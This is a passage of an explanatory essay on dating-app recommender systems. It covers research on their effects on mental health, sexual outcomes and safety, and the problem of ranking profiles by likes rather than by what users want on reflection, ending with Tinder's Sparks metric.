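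Statistical adjustment accounts only for differences that researchers have measured. In *Dating app use and depression symptoms in adolescents*, Nagata, Domingue and colleagues (2026) studied American teenagers, most of whom were too young to be allowed on dating apps. Only 0.9% had ever used one. After adjustment, these users scored 0.42 standard deviations higher than the others on symptoms of depression, with a wide margin of error (0.08 to 0.76) because there were few of them. Nagata and colleagues suggest that victimisation and unsafe behaviour online may explain the link. But a teenager who gets onto an adult dating app may already have had problems that the survey did not measure.

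### Burnout

Following the same people over time removes some of these doubts. *Burnt out and still single* (2026), by Sharabi and colleagues, surveyed 493 single, active dating app users four times over 12 weeks. On average, participants became more emotionally exhausted and more convinced that their efforts were futile. Researchers call this sense of futility inefficacy and treat both it and exhaustion as signs of burnout, a term borrowed from the study of work.

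The study tracked changes during use, so its result can't be explained only by exhausted people being more likely to download the apps. But it had no comparison group, and people who spent 12 weeks looking for a partner offline might tire of it too. Only 190 people remained in the final sample. The results exaggerate burnout if some of the others stopped answering because they had met someone, and understate it if they stopped because they were tired of using the apps.

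Depression, anxiety and loneliness predicted more exhaustion and inefficacy. This suggests the surveys may reflect influence in both directions, with unhappy people having a worse time on the apps and becoming unhappier as a result. People who used the apps compulsively were more exhausted but felt less inefficacy. Perhaps they keep swiping partly because they believe the next match will be the right one.

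Some discouragement sets in much faster. In Pronk and Denissen's experiment, described earlier, people became less confident that anyone would accept them within a single session. Neither study shows how long this discouragement lasts after someone stops.

### Tinder's arrival on campus

The closest thing to a causal test comes from how Tinder recruited its first users. In 2012 and 2013, its founders concentrated on fraternities and sororities, the social clubs that host many of the parties at American colleges. Whitney Wolfe Herd, then Tinder's marketing chief, toured the country persuading sorority members to install the app. She then visited the corresponding fraternity, whose members opened the app and saw women they knew. A student who promoted Tinder at Tufts University estimated in 2013 that 80% of fraternity and sorority members there used it, compared with 40% of all undergraduates.

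Büyükeren, Makarin and Xiong (2026), in *The Impact of Dating Apps on Young Adults*, used this difference to estimate Tinder's effect on students. Their data come from about 1.1 million responses to a health survey that some 500 colleges gave students between 2008 and 2019. They treated summer 2013 as the start of Tinder's full launch because Tinder introduced swiping and an Android version around then.

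Comparing members with other students would prove little, since members had more sexual partners even before Tinder existed. Comparing members before and after the launch wouldn't be enough either, because student life may have changed for other reasons. The researchers therefore compared the changes in the two groups, a method called difference-in-differences. Before the launch, members averaged about 2 sexual partners a year and other students 1.42. Suppose the averages afterwards were 2.25 and 1.45. The estimated effect would be

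(2.25 − 2.00) − (1.45 − 1.42) = 0.22.

The comparison removes the effect of anything that influenced both groups equally, such as a campus-wide change in attitudes. It assumes that the groups would have changed by the same amount without Tinder. That can't be proved, but the gap between them was fairly steady before 2013 and widened afterwards. The share of students who joined fraternities and sororities also stayed about the same, and the results held when the researchers adjusted for age, race, drinking and other characteristics.

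The table shows the main estimates. The averages cover all students in the survey.

| Outcome | Average | Change for members, relative to other students |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual partners in the past year | 1.49 | +0.22 |
| Had sex in the past 30 days | 52.0% | +2.9 points |
| In a relationship | 47.3% | +0.4 points (not significant) |
| Living with a partner | 11.4% | −0.3 points (not significant) |
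| Abusive relationship in the past year | 10.5% | No change |
| Sexual assault in the past year | 8.7% | +1.9 points |
| Chlamydia in the past year | 1.3% | +0.6 points |
| Severe depression in the past 30 days | 18.7% | −1.0 point |

These figures understate the effect on people who used Tinder, because some members never used it and many nonmembers did. One student's guess about Tufts implies that members were 40 percentage points more likely to use it. If the same gap held at other colleges, the effect per user is 0.22/0.4, or just over half a partner a year.

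**Sex and relationships.** Members had more sex and more partners after the launch, but they were no more likely to be in a relationship or live with a partner. This fits the model by Antler and colleagues in which faster introductions lead people to keep searching. But living together is a poor measure of commitment among 20-year-olds, and the survey did not ask whether relationships were serious. Members also reported no more relationship problems than before.

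The results differed for students outside fraternities and sororities. Büyükeren and colleagues compared colleges with many fraternity and sorority members to colleges with few, reasoning that Tinder spread from members to other students. At colleges with more members, other students became more likely to live with a partner after Tinder launched. Across all students, a 10-percentage-point difference in the share of members went with an increase of about 0.4 percentage points in cohabitation. Tinder may therefore have helped form couples among students who had fewer parties where they could meet people. This comparison is weaker than the main one because it assumes that different kinds of college would otherwise have changed in the same way.

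Büyükeren and colleagues conclude that Tinder made dating outcomes more unequal, especially among men, and created "superstars". The share of members with more than eight partners in a year rose by 0.6 percentage points, a large increase relative to the average of 1.7%. The share with at least one partner also rose, by 3.1 points from an average of 67.4%. About one in seven of the extra partners (0.031 out of 0.224) was a student's first that year, so most of the increase went to students who already had a partner. The survey didn't record which profiles students saw, so it can't show whether Tinder's ranking contributed to these changes.

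**Sexual assault.** The 1.9-point rise in reported assaults is the study's most serious finding. The survey did not ask where victims had met the person who assaulted them, so the increase could come from Tinder dates or from broader changes in how members met and behaved. It could also partly reflect greater willingness to report. A campus-wide change in attitudes would not affect the comparison, but a campaign aimed at fraternities and sororities might. In the comparison between colleges, the increase for the whole student body was small and not statistically significant.

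**Infections.** Relative to their averages, chlamydia diagnoses rose by almost half and the number of partners by 15%. More testing may well account for part of the difference, since members also became more likely to have had an HIV test. *Effects of Online Dating Apps on Marital and Health Outcomes* (2026) compared US counties, using a statistical technique meant to separate changes in dating-app use from other local changes. It found no evidence that more online dating raised average rates of sexually transmitted disease, though rates did rise in some groups. Both results can be right, because students are a small part of a county's population.

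The county study also found that a 1% increase in online dating lowered marriage rates by 0.40% and divorce rates by 0.33% in the era of mobile apps. Jung and Lusher found the opposite effect on divorce when they compared states by Tinder searches.

**Mental health.** Members' mental health improved slightly relative to other students'. An index of ten questions, on topics such as hopelessness, loneliness, anxiety and suicidal thoughts, improved by 0.033 standard deviations. After scaling for the share who used Tinder, the gain is about 0.08 standard deviations, enough to move a typical student from the 50th percentile to the 53rd. The comparison between colleges found no statistically significant gain for the whole student body.

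If Tinder had caused the gaps in distress that the surveys report, members' mental health should have worsened, but it improved slightly. This is good evidence that most of those gaps, at least among students, come from existing differences between people who use the apps and people who don't. The small average gain still existed alongside severe harm to some people, since the improvement was larger when the researchers left out students who had reported a sexual assault.

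The study is weaker evidence about dating apps today. Its data end in spring 2019, around the time Tinder announced that it had dropped its Elo score. It covers people in their first years on an app, surrounded by thousands of others their age, not 35-year-olds who have been swiping for a decade. The kind of burnout Sharabi and colleagues measured might appear only later. The study also can't separate the effects of the recommender from those of the rest of the app. Students might have had much the same experience if Tinder had shown them profiles in random order.

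### Who fares better and worse

Büyükeren and colleagues report a stronger improvement in mental health among women than among men. On the overall index, the evidence for this difference is weak. The gains were 0.037 standard deviations for women and 0.025 for men, and the gap is smaller than its standard error. The difference is clearer elsewhere in the survey. After the launch, the share of female members who said depression had harmed their studies fell by 1.2 percentage points relative to other women, while the share among men did not fall. Fewer women also said that an eating disorder had harmed their studies, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that Tinder damaged women's body image in general. But the increase in reported sexual assault was nearly 20% larger for women than for men.

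The researchers think students may have felt better because they received more romantic attention. A student at Elon College described Tinder in 2014 as "a huge ego boost", with plenty of matches and compliments. If that is the reason, the benefit should depend on how many matches someone gets, but the study had no data on matches to test this. A man like Omar, whom the app seldom shows to anyone, may be disappointed and receive no compliments.

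Dating apps benefit gay, lesbian and bisexual people mainly by making potential partners easier to find. About 3% of the students in the American survey were gay or lesbian. At that rate, a gay student who knew 100 men on campus would know three gay men on average, and might not know which three. An app can show him single gay men for miles around. It also shows him when interest is mutual, so he doesn't have to risk approaching someone who turns out to be straight or hostile. Online dating is widespread among same-sex couples, which suggests that these advantages matter a great deal.

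Surveys of these groups also report less negative results than general surveys. *Depathologizing Queer Adults' Dating App Use in Canada* found that heavier use was associated with higher life satisfaction and self-esteem, but not with depression or anxiety. Many participants had struggled with their mental health, and nearly half reported a depression diagnosis. In interviews, they described adjusting how they used the apps to limit the bad effects. The survey compared heavier users with lighter ones, not with non-users.

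*Dating Application Use and Its Relationship with Mental Health Outcomes* surveyed men who have sex with men in Thai cities, including both users and non-users of dating apps. Average depression scores were 6.7 for current users, 6.4 for past users and 5.8 for men who had never used an app, differences that could easily be due to chance. Men who used the apps late at night had about twice the odds of psychological distress, but the distress may have come first and kept them awake.

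These studies have the same weakness as those that found harm. People with higher self-esteem may simply use the apps more. The argument based on the number of available partners is stronger, and it should also apply to straight people who live in small towns or have unusual requirements. But the campus study offers little direct support for it, because Tinder's effect on sexual activity was larger at big colleges than at small ones and did not differ significantly by sexual orientation. An app may help people more when it sorts through many potential partners than when it finds partners for people who have few nearby.

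### Reported offenders

A small average effect on wellbeing doesn't rule out rare, severe harms. The recommender affects the risk of these harms because it helps determine how many people a dangerous user can reach.

The best-documented case is that of Stephen Matthews, a Denver cardiologist. The Markup's *Dating App Cover-Up* (2025), the result of an 18-month investigation by the Dating Apps Reporting Project, describes the case. A woman first reported Matthews to Hinge for rape in September 2020. Match Group's policy was to ban all accounts associated with anyone reported for assault, but he was still on its apps in January 2023. That month, another woman reported him for rape, and four days later he drugged a woman he had matched with on Hinge. In 2024, a jury convicted him on 35 counts involving 11 women, and a judge sentenced him to 158 years to life in prison.

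Hinge had also promoted Matthews in Standouts, its feed of the profiles that attract the most attention, where a former classmate saw him in autumn 2022. By then, at least one woman had reported him to Hinge for rape.

A ranking based on likes can easily produce this result. Matthews was a doctor who used his own name and photographs, and the women who liked his profile knew nothing about what happened on his dates. If 200 women like a man's profile and one reports him for rape, software that counts only likes will rank him near the top. To prevent this, the report has to override the likes. A company can't establish the truth of every accusation, but it can keep an accused user out of its featured profiles while it investigates.

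Several survivors sued in Denver in December 2025. They allege that Match Group told a woman who had reported Matthews that it had "permanently banned" him, although he remained active on Hinge (The Markup, *Dating app rape survivors file lawsuit accusing Hinge, Tinder of accommodating rapists*, 2025). No court has tested that allegation yet.

Bans were also easy to evade. Starting in April 2024, the reporters created Tinder accounts and reported them for sexual assault. After Tinder banned the accounts, the reporters used methods from online guides to open new ones with the same names, birthdays and photographs. They could also join Hinge, OkCupid and Plenty of Fish with those details. Match Group's central database, Sentinel, holds banned users' photographs, birth dates and internet addresses. But internal documents showed that the company blocked people across its apps only by phone number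 and email address, which are easy to change. OkCupid's safety team had a tool that could also recognise banned photographs.

An offender who returns in this way has no reports against the new account. If the app also shows newcomers to many users to find out who likes them, the offender's profile will reach new people.

Match Group replied that it takes every report seriously and vigilantly removes accounts that break its rules, but it did not dispute that it had kept detailed records of harm without publishing them. The company had promised a public report on the subject, and the Pulitzer Center says that mentions of the promise disappeared from the company's website after the investigation. The investigation shows that Match Group's safeguards failed, but without the company's records, outsiders can't calculate how often dates arranged through its apps end in assault, or whether they are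 more dangerous than other first dates.

Criminal background checks would not have flagged Matthews, who had no criminal record. Companies can also mislead users about their screening. Match Group agreed to pay $650,000 to settle New Jersey's allegations that it had done so, according to *Dating sites discover all's not fair in love in New Jersey* (2026).

### Scammers and Face Check

Scammers pose a similar problem for the recommender on a much larger scale. In a romance scam, a fraudster pretends to fall in love with someone and then asks for money. Americans reported losing $1.47 billion this way in 2025, in over 70,000 reports, or about $21,000 per report (Shiel, 2026, *New US law requires dating apps to include warnings on romance scams*). The total includes romance scams that began outside dating apps.

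In September 2025, US senators Hassan and Blackburn (2025) wrote to Match Group to demand documents about fraud on its apps. Congress's Joint Economic Committee published the results of its inquiry in October 2026. Greig (2026) reports in *Congressional probe faults Match Group* that ordinary users of Tinder and Hinge matched with almost 1.5 million scammers and other bad actors between January and September 2025.

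The committee also found that Tinder favoured the profiles of scammers and other bad actors over those of ordinary users when choosing whom to show, and that Match Group knew this. Between May 2024 and December 2025, views of the median scammer's profile on Tinder rose more than eightfold.

A likely reason is that scammers do well on the measures the recommender uses to rank profiles. Tinder gives priority to active users and takes account of how often others like a profile. A scammer can choose the most attractive photographs and stay online all day because it is a job. Suppose 60% of women like a fake profile and 30% like Tom's. A system that maximises likes will show the fake profile more often, and the likes from those extra views will reinforce its ranking. This can happen without anyone at the company intending it, and preventing it requires software that detects and removes scammers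 before the system ranks profiles.

The committee criticised that software too. Internal documents indicated that Tinder had not updated some of its detection models in years, although a Match Group official called this claim "false and misleading". The company introduced a newer model in early 2026, after the committee pressed it on the subject.

Match Group's main measure against fake profiles is Face Check, which requires new Tinder users to take a video selfie. The company told the committee that pilot tests in the US reduced users' interactions with scam accounts by 70%. Yoel Roth, a senior Match Group official, said that the committee's report mischaracterised the company's work and that the company had made the largest safety advances in its history over the past year.

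A 70% reduction would be a big improvement, but the figure comes from the company and can include only accounts it has identified as scams. Face Check should work best against people who use someone else's photographs. It is less useful against a fraudster who appears as himself, and it would not have stopped Matthews from opening his first account. It could have helped keep him from returning if the company had compared each new selfie with the faces of banned users.

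Victims of romance scams often move to another messaging service and keep talking to the scammer long after the dating app has deleted the account. The Romance Scam Prevention Act, signed in October 2026, will require dating services to notify everyone who has communicated with a user they ban for fraud. As Shiel describes it, the requirement covers only fraud, so a service would not have to warn a woman who had matched with a man banned for rape.

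## Why is it hard to learn what people want on reflection?

A woman who likes a scammer's profile would take back the like if she knew who had posted it. Likes for honest profiles have a milder version of this problem, because they record what Maya wants after looking at someone's photographs for a few seconds. She cares about what happens later, mostly off the app, such as whether she enjoys the date and whether she is glad a year later that she went. Even a company that didn't want to keep her single would have to guess these outcomes from her likes and replies.

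### What the app counts decides which ranking wins

Suppose an app tests two rankings, showing women 1,000 profiles under each. The figures are invented.

| | Ranking A | Ranking B |
|---|---|---|
| Likes | 400 (40% of profiles) | 200 (20% of profiles) |
| Dates | 40 (10% of likes) | 40 (20% of likes) |
| Dates after which the woman wants a second | 8 (20% of dates) | 20 (50% of dates) |
| Wishes for a second date, as a share of profiles | 0.8% | 2% |

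A dating app might compare two rankings, A, which favours men who photograph well, and B, which favours men who are good company. In this example, A gets twice as many likes as B, and the two show no clear difference in the number of dates. B does better only in how often people want a second date, which the app doesn't see. An engineer who compared the rankings by likes would keep A and record an improvement.

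Research on dating recommenders, including work by Tomita and by Kishimoto and colleagues, mostly relies on proxies such as matches and logins. Sekiya and colleagues report a measure called "average dates", which their models predict when the app makes its recommendations, before anyone has met.

### An impulsive self and a reflective self

A platform can harm its users by giving them more of whatever they consume, even if it cares only about their happiness. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) explains this with a mathematical model in which the platform goes wrong because it treats behaviour as a reliable sign of what people want. The paper gives the example of a party guest who eats nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host can't tell from this whether to refill the bowl, because the guest may have loved the chips or may be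 hoping the host will move them out of reach.

In the model, each user has an impulsive self, which reacts only to the item on the screen, and a reflective self, which thinks ahead. With probability *p*, an item triggers the impulsive self, and the user goes on to the next item without considering whether to stop. Otherwise the reflective self decides. It gets an average value *v* from each item until it has had enough, and after each item there is a probability *q* that it still wants more. *W* is the value of what the user could otherwise have done with the time spent on each item.

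The reflective self wants 1/(1 − *q*) items on average. Once it has had enough, the impulsive self adds another *p*/(1 − *p*), which bring no value but still take up time. The averages for a visit are therefore

items viewed = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

net benefit = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*).

On a dating app, each item is a profile. Suppose Maya wants to look at ten profiles in an evening (*q* = 0.9), each worth 3 to her, and her time is worth 1 per profile. Kleinberg and colleagues call *p* "moreishness". The table shows what happens as the app increases *p*, for instance by showing a striking photograph as soon as she finishes with the previous profile.

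| Moreishness (*p*) | Profiles viewed | Net benefit to Maya |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 20 |
| 0.80 | 14 | 16 |
| 0.90 | 19 | 11 |
| 0.95 | 29 | 1 |
| 0.96 | 0 | 0 |

At 0.96, an average visit would leave Maya worse off by 4, so her reflective self, which decides whether to open the app, stops opening it. A company that saw only the middle column would think it was pleasing her more and more until she suddenly quit.

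Engagement can also be misleading when users aren't acting on impulse. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that if the content with the most engagement is worse for users than the best available content, it must either be more moreish or hold their interest for longer while giving them less per item. Their example of the second case is a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have been enough. A poor dating recommender could have the same effect. If Maya needs 20 profiles worth 1.8 each to get what she came for, instead of ten worth 3 each, she looks at twice as many profiles but her net benefit falls from 20 to 16.

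Engagement isn't always a bad proxy. If more gripping profiles are also more enjoyable to look at, her benefit and her time on the app can rise together, at least up to a point. But the company can't tell from session lengths alone whether this is happening.

The model fits an evening of swiping better than a search for a partner. It assumes that items are similar in value and that the reflective self correctly predicts the average value of a visit. But in dating, one profile in several hundred may be worth more than all the others together, and nobody knows in advance which one.

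*Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) argues that the signals people produce in large volumes disproportionately reflect fast, emotional reactions. This concern applies strongly to swipes. Maya may swipe on fifty profiles in ten minutes, write to three people in a week and agree to one date in a month, so the app has the least data on the decisions she thinks about most.

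### What other recommenders learned by asking

The model predicts that people asked about recommendations will sometimes reject what their behaviour suggests they like. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) tested this on 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each person, and the researchers also retrieved the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. The users then said whether they wanted to see more tweets like each one.

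Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with its algorithm than with the newest-first order. Yet users rated the tweets the algorithm chose only slightly higher, by 0.06 standard deviations, and rated its political tweets lower, by 0.18. For political tweets, the ranking that kept people on the site longer was therefore not the one they said they preferred.

The researchers also simulated a ranking based on the users' answers. It contained less anger and partisanship, but mainly because people had rejected tweets from their political opponents and tweets attacking their own side. Tweets attacking their opponents stayed about as common. Nobody used this ranking on Twitter, and it could draw on only about 20 tweets per person, half of them already picked for engagement. Still, the result suggests that considered answers can be one-sided. The effect may depend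 on the subject. Milli and colleagues cite a Facebook study in which ranking by stated preference reduced people's exposure to their own racial or religious group, compared with ranking by engagement. If dating worked the same way, asking people what they want would weaken the racial pattern that recommenders learn from likes.

Meta has tested survey-based rankings on real users at a much larger scale. *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes asking randomly chosen Facebook users how well a video they had just seen matched their interests. When the company's older rules identified a video as a match, users agreed only 48.3% of the time. A model trained on the survey answers raised this to 63.2%. In a test on more than 10 million people, a ranking that used the model increased high survey ratings by 5.4% and total engagement by 5.2%. Higher ratings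 are unsurprising, since Meta trained the model to predict them, but the rise in engagement shows that a company can use survey answers in its rankings without reducing engagement.

What a company learns about its users' preferences depends on which question it asks them. In *Retentive Relevance*, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues compared three survey questions on a large social media platform: whether a video matched the user's interests, whether it had been worth their time, and how likely they were to return for more posts like it. Answers about returning raised the accuracy of predictions about who would come back the next day from 78% to 83%. Answers about whether the video had been worth their time made no significant difference. A company that chose its survey question by how well it predicted retention would drop the question about time well spent, which is the closest of the three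 to what people would endorse on reflection. In a 14-day test, a ranking based on the question about returning raised the number of sessions per user by 0.03%, though complaints about content fell by more.

Meta also lets people on Instagram and Facebook read and edit a list of the interests its software has inferred about them. Guo, Mirghaderi and colleagues (2026), in *CLEAR*, report that 393 users judged about 88.5% of the listed interests accurate. Of the interests they rejected, 41% came from content they had viewed without being interested in it, and 29% were interests they no longer had.

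People can add interests too. On Instagram, users liked 11.55% of the recommendations that matched an interest they had declared and 9.90% of the others. But they were slightly more likely to skip the matching videos within three seconds, and they watched them for 10% less time on average. A system would promote these videos if it ranked by likes but demote them if it ranked by watch time. The videos may have differed in other ways, so the comparison doesn't show that declaring an interest caused these differences.

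None of this would help if people were bad at judging what they will like. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *You Know What You Will Like*, tested this with data from MovieLens, a film recommendation site that had asked its members how they would rate films they hadn't seen. In 551 cases, the member rated the film at least a day later. The members' guesses correlated at 0.69 with those later ratings, compared with 0.34 for the site's predictions and 0.54 to 0.59 for recommenders the researchers trained. But the best recommenders did about as well as the members at ranking each member's own films.

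Guesses about other films could not replace a guess about the film in question. Members seem to have known something about each film that wasn't in their records, perhaps from a trailer or a friend. The 551 cases cover only films that people later watched and rated, so the result is weaker evidence about films they avoided.

### Why dating is harder

Recommending dates is harder than recommending films, partly because both people have to like each other. The table of rankings A and B counted only the women's wishes. Suppose the men want a second date after 60% of the dates under ranking A and 20% under ranking B, and that each person's wish is independent of the other's. Both people then want to meet again after 4.8 dates under A (40 × 0.2 × 0.6) and 4 under B (40 × 0.5 × 0.2), so A is better once the men's wishes are counted too. An app that learned perfectly what women wanted on reflection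 could therefore still choose the worse ranking.

Job sites face a similar problem. *A Job I Like or a Job I Can Get* (2026) uses two randomised field experiments to compare recommendations based on what job seekers prefer, on their chances of being hired, and on both. It treats ranking jobs by either one alone as out of line with job seekers' welfare. But its algorithms serve only job seekers, while a dating app has to weigh Tom's satisfaction as heavily as Maya's.

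People also drop out of the data when the app works for them. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that a platform look at how many people choose to come back, as well as how long they stay, because people avoid a service that wastes their time. The survey question about returning relies on a similar idea. But on a dating app, Maya might answer that she is very unlikely to return because she has just met Tom.

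Asking the remaining users whether they are satisfied doesn't solve this. Suppose 100 people use each ranking. Under A, 10 find partners and leave, and 45 of the 90 who remain are satisfied. Under B, 30 find partners and leave, and 28 of the 70 who remain are satisfied. An in-app survey would show 50% satisfaction for A and 40% for B. If those who left are also satisfied, the figures for all 100 people are 55% for A and 58% for B.

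Results are also slow and rare. Facebook can ask about a video seconds after it ends, but Maya may not meet Tom for two weeks, and most likes never lead to a date. Suppose one woman in ten answers a question after her date. From 1,000 profiles under each ranking, the app would hear on average of 0.8 wishes for a second date under A and 2 under B. By chance alone, A would do at least as well as B about a third of the time. The difference would become fairly clear after about 20,000 profiles each, when the expected counts are 16 and 40. Likes show a difference between the rankings within the first few hundred profiles, so an impatient team will use likes. If the company asked about relationships a year later, it would probably have changed the ranking several times by then.

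Attraction between two people depends partly on what happens when they meet, which is why questionnaires did so badly at predicting it among speed-daters. A film is already fixed before anyone watches it, and MovieLens members could often tell what they would think of one. Before their date, Maya may have no settled view of Tom for the app to discover, however carefully it asks. She can say what she thinks of smoking, having children or living in the countryside. Her answers rule some men out, but they are little help in predicting which of the others she will want to see again.

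People also use the apps for different things. Someone who wants a single night may consider a date a success and not want a second. Someone who has left a long marriage may want company without commitment, then want something else a few months later. Ranking B is better only for people who share the goal measured in the last row of the table. Asking "Are you glad you went?" would suit more users than asking about a second date, but two people could both say yes for reasons that call for different recommendations.

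### Is it paternalistic to discount a like?

Suppose an app finds that Maya enjoys dates with men like Omar more than dates with men like Tom, although she likes profiles like Tom's twice as often. The app could then move Omar up her list. The objection is that Maya is an adult, her likes are her own choices, and a company that gives them less weight for her own good is treating her like a child.

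Kleinberg and colleagues treat the reflective self's wishes as the person's actual preferences and the impulsive self's as an obstacle. That assumption is reasonable for potato chips but less obviously so for romance. Attraction is partly impulsive, and few people want a partner whom they approve of but don't desire. People can also misjudge what they want when they reflect on it. In the 43-country study of ideals, people rated looks as less important than they turned out to be. An app that ignored Maya's likes and followed her considered answers would therefore sometimes have a less accurate picture of what she wants.

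The usual reply, as in the debate over racial preferences, is that every ranking steers a user. Ranking by likes steers her towards people who appeal within seconds, and a random order puts most of the people she would enjoy meeting far down the list. So the company can't defend ranking by likes on the grounds that it leaves her alone.

This reply is correct, but it doesn't fully answer the objection. A taxi driver has to take some route, but the passenger still chooses the destination. The strength of the objection depends on where the company gets its idea of Maya's interests. If she told the app last week to stop showing her men who want something casual, and it still leaves them out after she likes one tonight, it is following her instruction. If it moves Omar up because of how she rated her own dates, it is learning from her judgement, although it should tell her so. If it moves him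 up because women of her age and education tend to be happier with men like him, it is replacing her choice with other people's experience, and the objection is strong.

It has even more force when the goal isn't the user's. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) randomly assigned 9,386 people to their usual social media rankings or to alternatives intended to benefit society, delivered through a browser extension for six months. Its full title reports less polarisation with no sacrifice of engagement. Reducing polarisation may be a good reason to change a ranking, but it is different from giving people what they would want on reflection. An app that guaranteed racial diversity to reduce segregation would also be pursuing a public goal and would need to defend it as one.

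Companies can profit from the idea of reflective interests. A company could tell Maya that its judgment of what she wants is more accurate than her likes, then rank profiles in whatever way sells the most subscriptions, and she couldn't check. She would be safer if the app showed her what it was inferring about her and let her switch back to a ranking based on her likes. Users also have much less reason to call a change paternalistic if they can see and reverse it.

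### Asking, controls and hindsight

Asking people in advance is the simplest remedy, but its main drawback is that most don't answer. On MovieLens, 98.8% of three million prompts went unanswered. The Knight-Georgetown Institute says that using surveys as ranking signals is "far from pervasive". People who do answer may also give answers that involve no trade-offs. On a questionnaire, for example, Maya can call kindness, humour, looks and ambition all essential.

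A fixed budget makes Maya choose between traits. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) asked young adults to divide a limited number of coins among types of post according to how much they wanted to see each, then compared their choices with how they engaged with a mock feed of eight posts. The study looked for people who engaged with low-quality news after giving it one coin or none. A dating app could ask Maya to divide ten coins between traits in the same way and compare the result with her likes. This would show where her answers and behaviour disagree, but not which is right.

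Given the film results, a dating app might also ask users about particular people. Before Maya messages Tom, for example, it could ask how much she expects to enjoy an evening with him. To test her guess, it would have to ask again after the date and see whether her guess or its own prediction was closer. If people guess badly about strangers, the company would know to drop the question.

User controls avoid much of the paternalism problem because the user decides when to overrule her own behaviour. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *CTRL-Rec*, built a film recommender that accepts requests in ordinary language. A language model judges how well sample films fit sample requests, and a smaller, faster model learns to imitate it. The recommender then adds this judgement to its usual score:

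score = predicted engagement + weight × fit with the request.

In a test with 19 users of the film site Letterboxd, each person spent eight minutes with this system and eight with ordinary filters for genre and decade. On a seven-point scale, satisfaction with the recommendations averaged 5.7 with written requests and 4.9 without, and sense of control averaged 5.4 with them and 4.4 without. People marked 16% of the films as interesting with requests and 14% without, not a significant difference. The researchers gave the requests so much weight that they almost entirely determined the lists, so the test doesn't show what balance would work best. The test was also small and short, and its participants were film enthusiasts.

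On a dating app, Maya could ask for "someone who would rather meet this week than text for a month". That would be more useful to her than a height filter, and she could change it the next day. But controls help only people who use them and make sensible requests. Carroll and colleagues cite research finding that people rarely use existing controls and that the controls often don't work. A control also has to affect every stage of the software. When Guo and colleagues randomly removed the components that act on newly declared interests, the share of those interests that received a matching video the same day fell by 33.5 percentage points.

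Some controls change an app's pace instead of its ranking. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest inserting breaks, which give people a chance to reflect on whether to continue. If many people close the app as soon as a break appears, the company learns that they were no longer enjoying it. This would show a dating app when people are wasting their evenings, but not whom they should meet.

Hindsight ratings come closest to measuring reflective interests, because Maya gives them after she knows what happened. Of these remedies, only they would directly reveal ranking B's advantage. Some apps already ask users about their dates. But the ratings are scarce, and they cover only people whom the ranking showed Maya and she agreed to meet, so the app can't get her rating of Omar if it never shows him to her.

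It is also hard to know when to ask. The morning after a date, Maya may be delighted with Tom, who then never calls. A year later her answer would be better informed, but by then her life will have adapted to the outcome. If she is living happily with Tom, she will probably say that the app served her well. If the app had shown her Omar instead, she might be living happily with him and say the same. Her later answers can therefore help identify a bad ranking, but not the better of two good ones. Just after a painful break-up, she may also condemn a relationship that she would have called good a year earlier and might call good again in five years.

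The most practical approach is to use a few careful answers to interpret the plentiful data. Meta's survey model learns from survey answers which combinations of the main system's existing predictions, such as the chance of a like, go with real interest. It can then estimate how people who weren't surveyed would answer. A dating app could do the same with date ratings. Suppose it learns from 2,000 rated dates that people wanted a second date half the time when both had written long messages beforehand, and a fifth of the time otherwise. It could then favour pairs who are likely to write each other long messages, a signal for which it can collect millions of examples.

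Long messages may stop predicting good dates once the app starts selecting for them. The two went together under the old ranking, when nobody was selecting for length. The new ranking will also pick out people who love writing and never want to meet. To notice this, the app would have to keep asking a random sample of daters how things went, including people who have stopped using it.

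## What happens when apps aim for better outcomes?

Dating companies recently gained a commercial reason to aim for something other than likes. The industry's worldwide revenue fell for the first time in 2025, according to Marketplace's *How dating apps hope to win users back* (2026), and tired users are leaving. Some companies have responded by aiming for conversations or dates. Other companies never depended on subscriptions.

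### Tinder's Sparks

Spencer Rascoff became chief executive of Match Group in February 2025 and took over Tinder that July. Umoh (2026) reports in *Tinder revolutionized dating, then stopped innovating* that when Rascoff asked Tinder's staff what success looked like, many stared blankly, and those who answered often named quarterly profit targets.

Rascoff gave them a different target. Sparks is the number of users who get into a conversation with at least six back-and-forth exchanges. Tinder chose six because its analysis of millions of messages suggested that conversations of that length were more likely to turn to flirting and plans to meet. A second measure, Sparks Coverage, is the percentage of users who have such a conversation in a given period. The two are related by

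Sparks = number of users × Sparks Coverage.

In March 2026, Tinder had 7% fewer monthly users than a year earlier, but coverage was 6% higher. Together, these changes should have reduced Sparks by about 1% (0.93 × 1.06 ≈ 0.99), which matches the figure in Match Group's *MTCH Q1 2026 Earnings Call* (2026).

Coverage can rise even if nobody's conversations improve. Suppose 30 of 100 users reach a Spark, and seven of the other 70 delete the app. Coverage rises from 30% to 32.3%, a relative increase of more than 7%, only because users without a Spark left. This probably doesn't fully explain the rise at Tinder, because the app was losing users even faster in March 2025, when coverage fell slightly. But the number of Sparks is still the more trustworthy measure, because losing users can't raise it.

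In July 2026, Tinder began ranking profiles by the chance that two users will match and go on to reach a Spark. DatingNews reports that Tinder's recommenders had previously balanced several objectives, including likes, retention and revenue, so users who suspected that money influenced their suggestions were right. That doesn't prove that Tinder hid good matches from them, since a revenue objective could also work by favouring profiles that tempt people to buy extras.

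The table shows how each measure compared with the same period a year earlier.

| Period | Sparks | Sparks Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | −11% | −1% |
| March 2026 | −1% | +6% |
| April to June 2026 | −4% | +2% |
| July 2026 | −1% | +5% |
| August 2026 | +2% | +6% |

By August, more people were having long conversations than a year before, although the two August figures imply that Tinder still had about 4% fewer users. The timing fits the new ranking, but coverage had risen just as much in March, before the change, so part of the summer's improvement only made up for a weak spring. Tinder was also rebranding and adding features at the time. Randomly assigning users to the old or new ranking and comparing the results would separate these causes, but Match Group does not appear to have published such a comparison.

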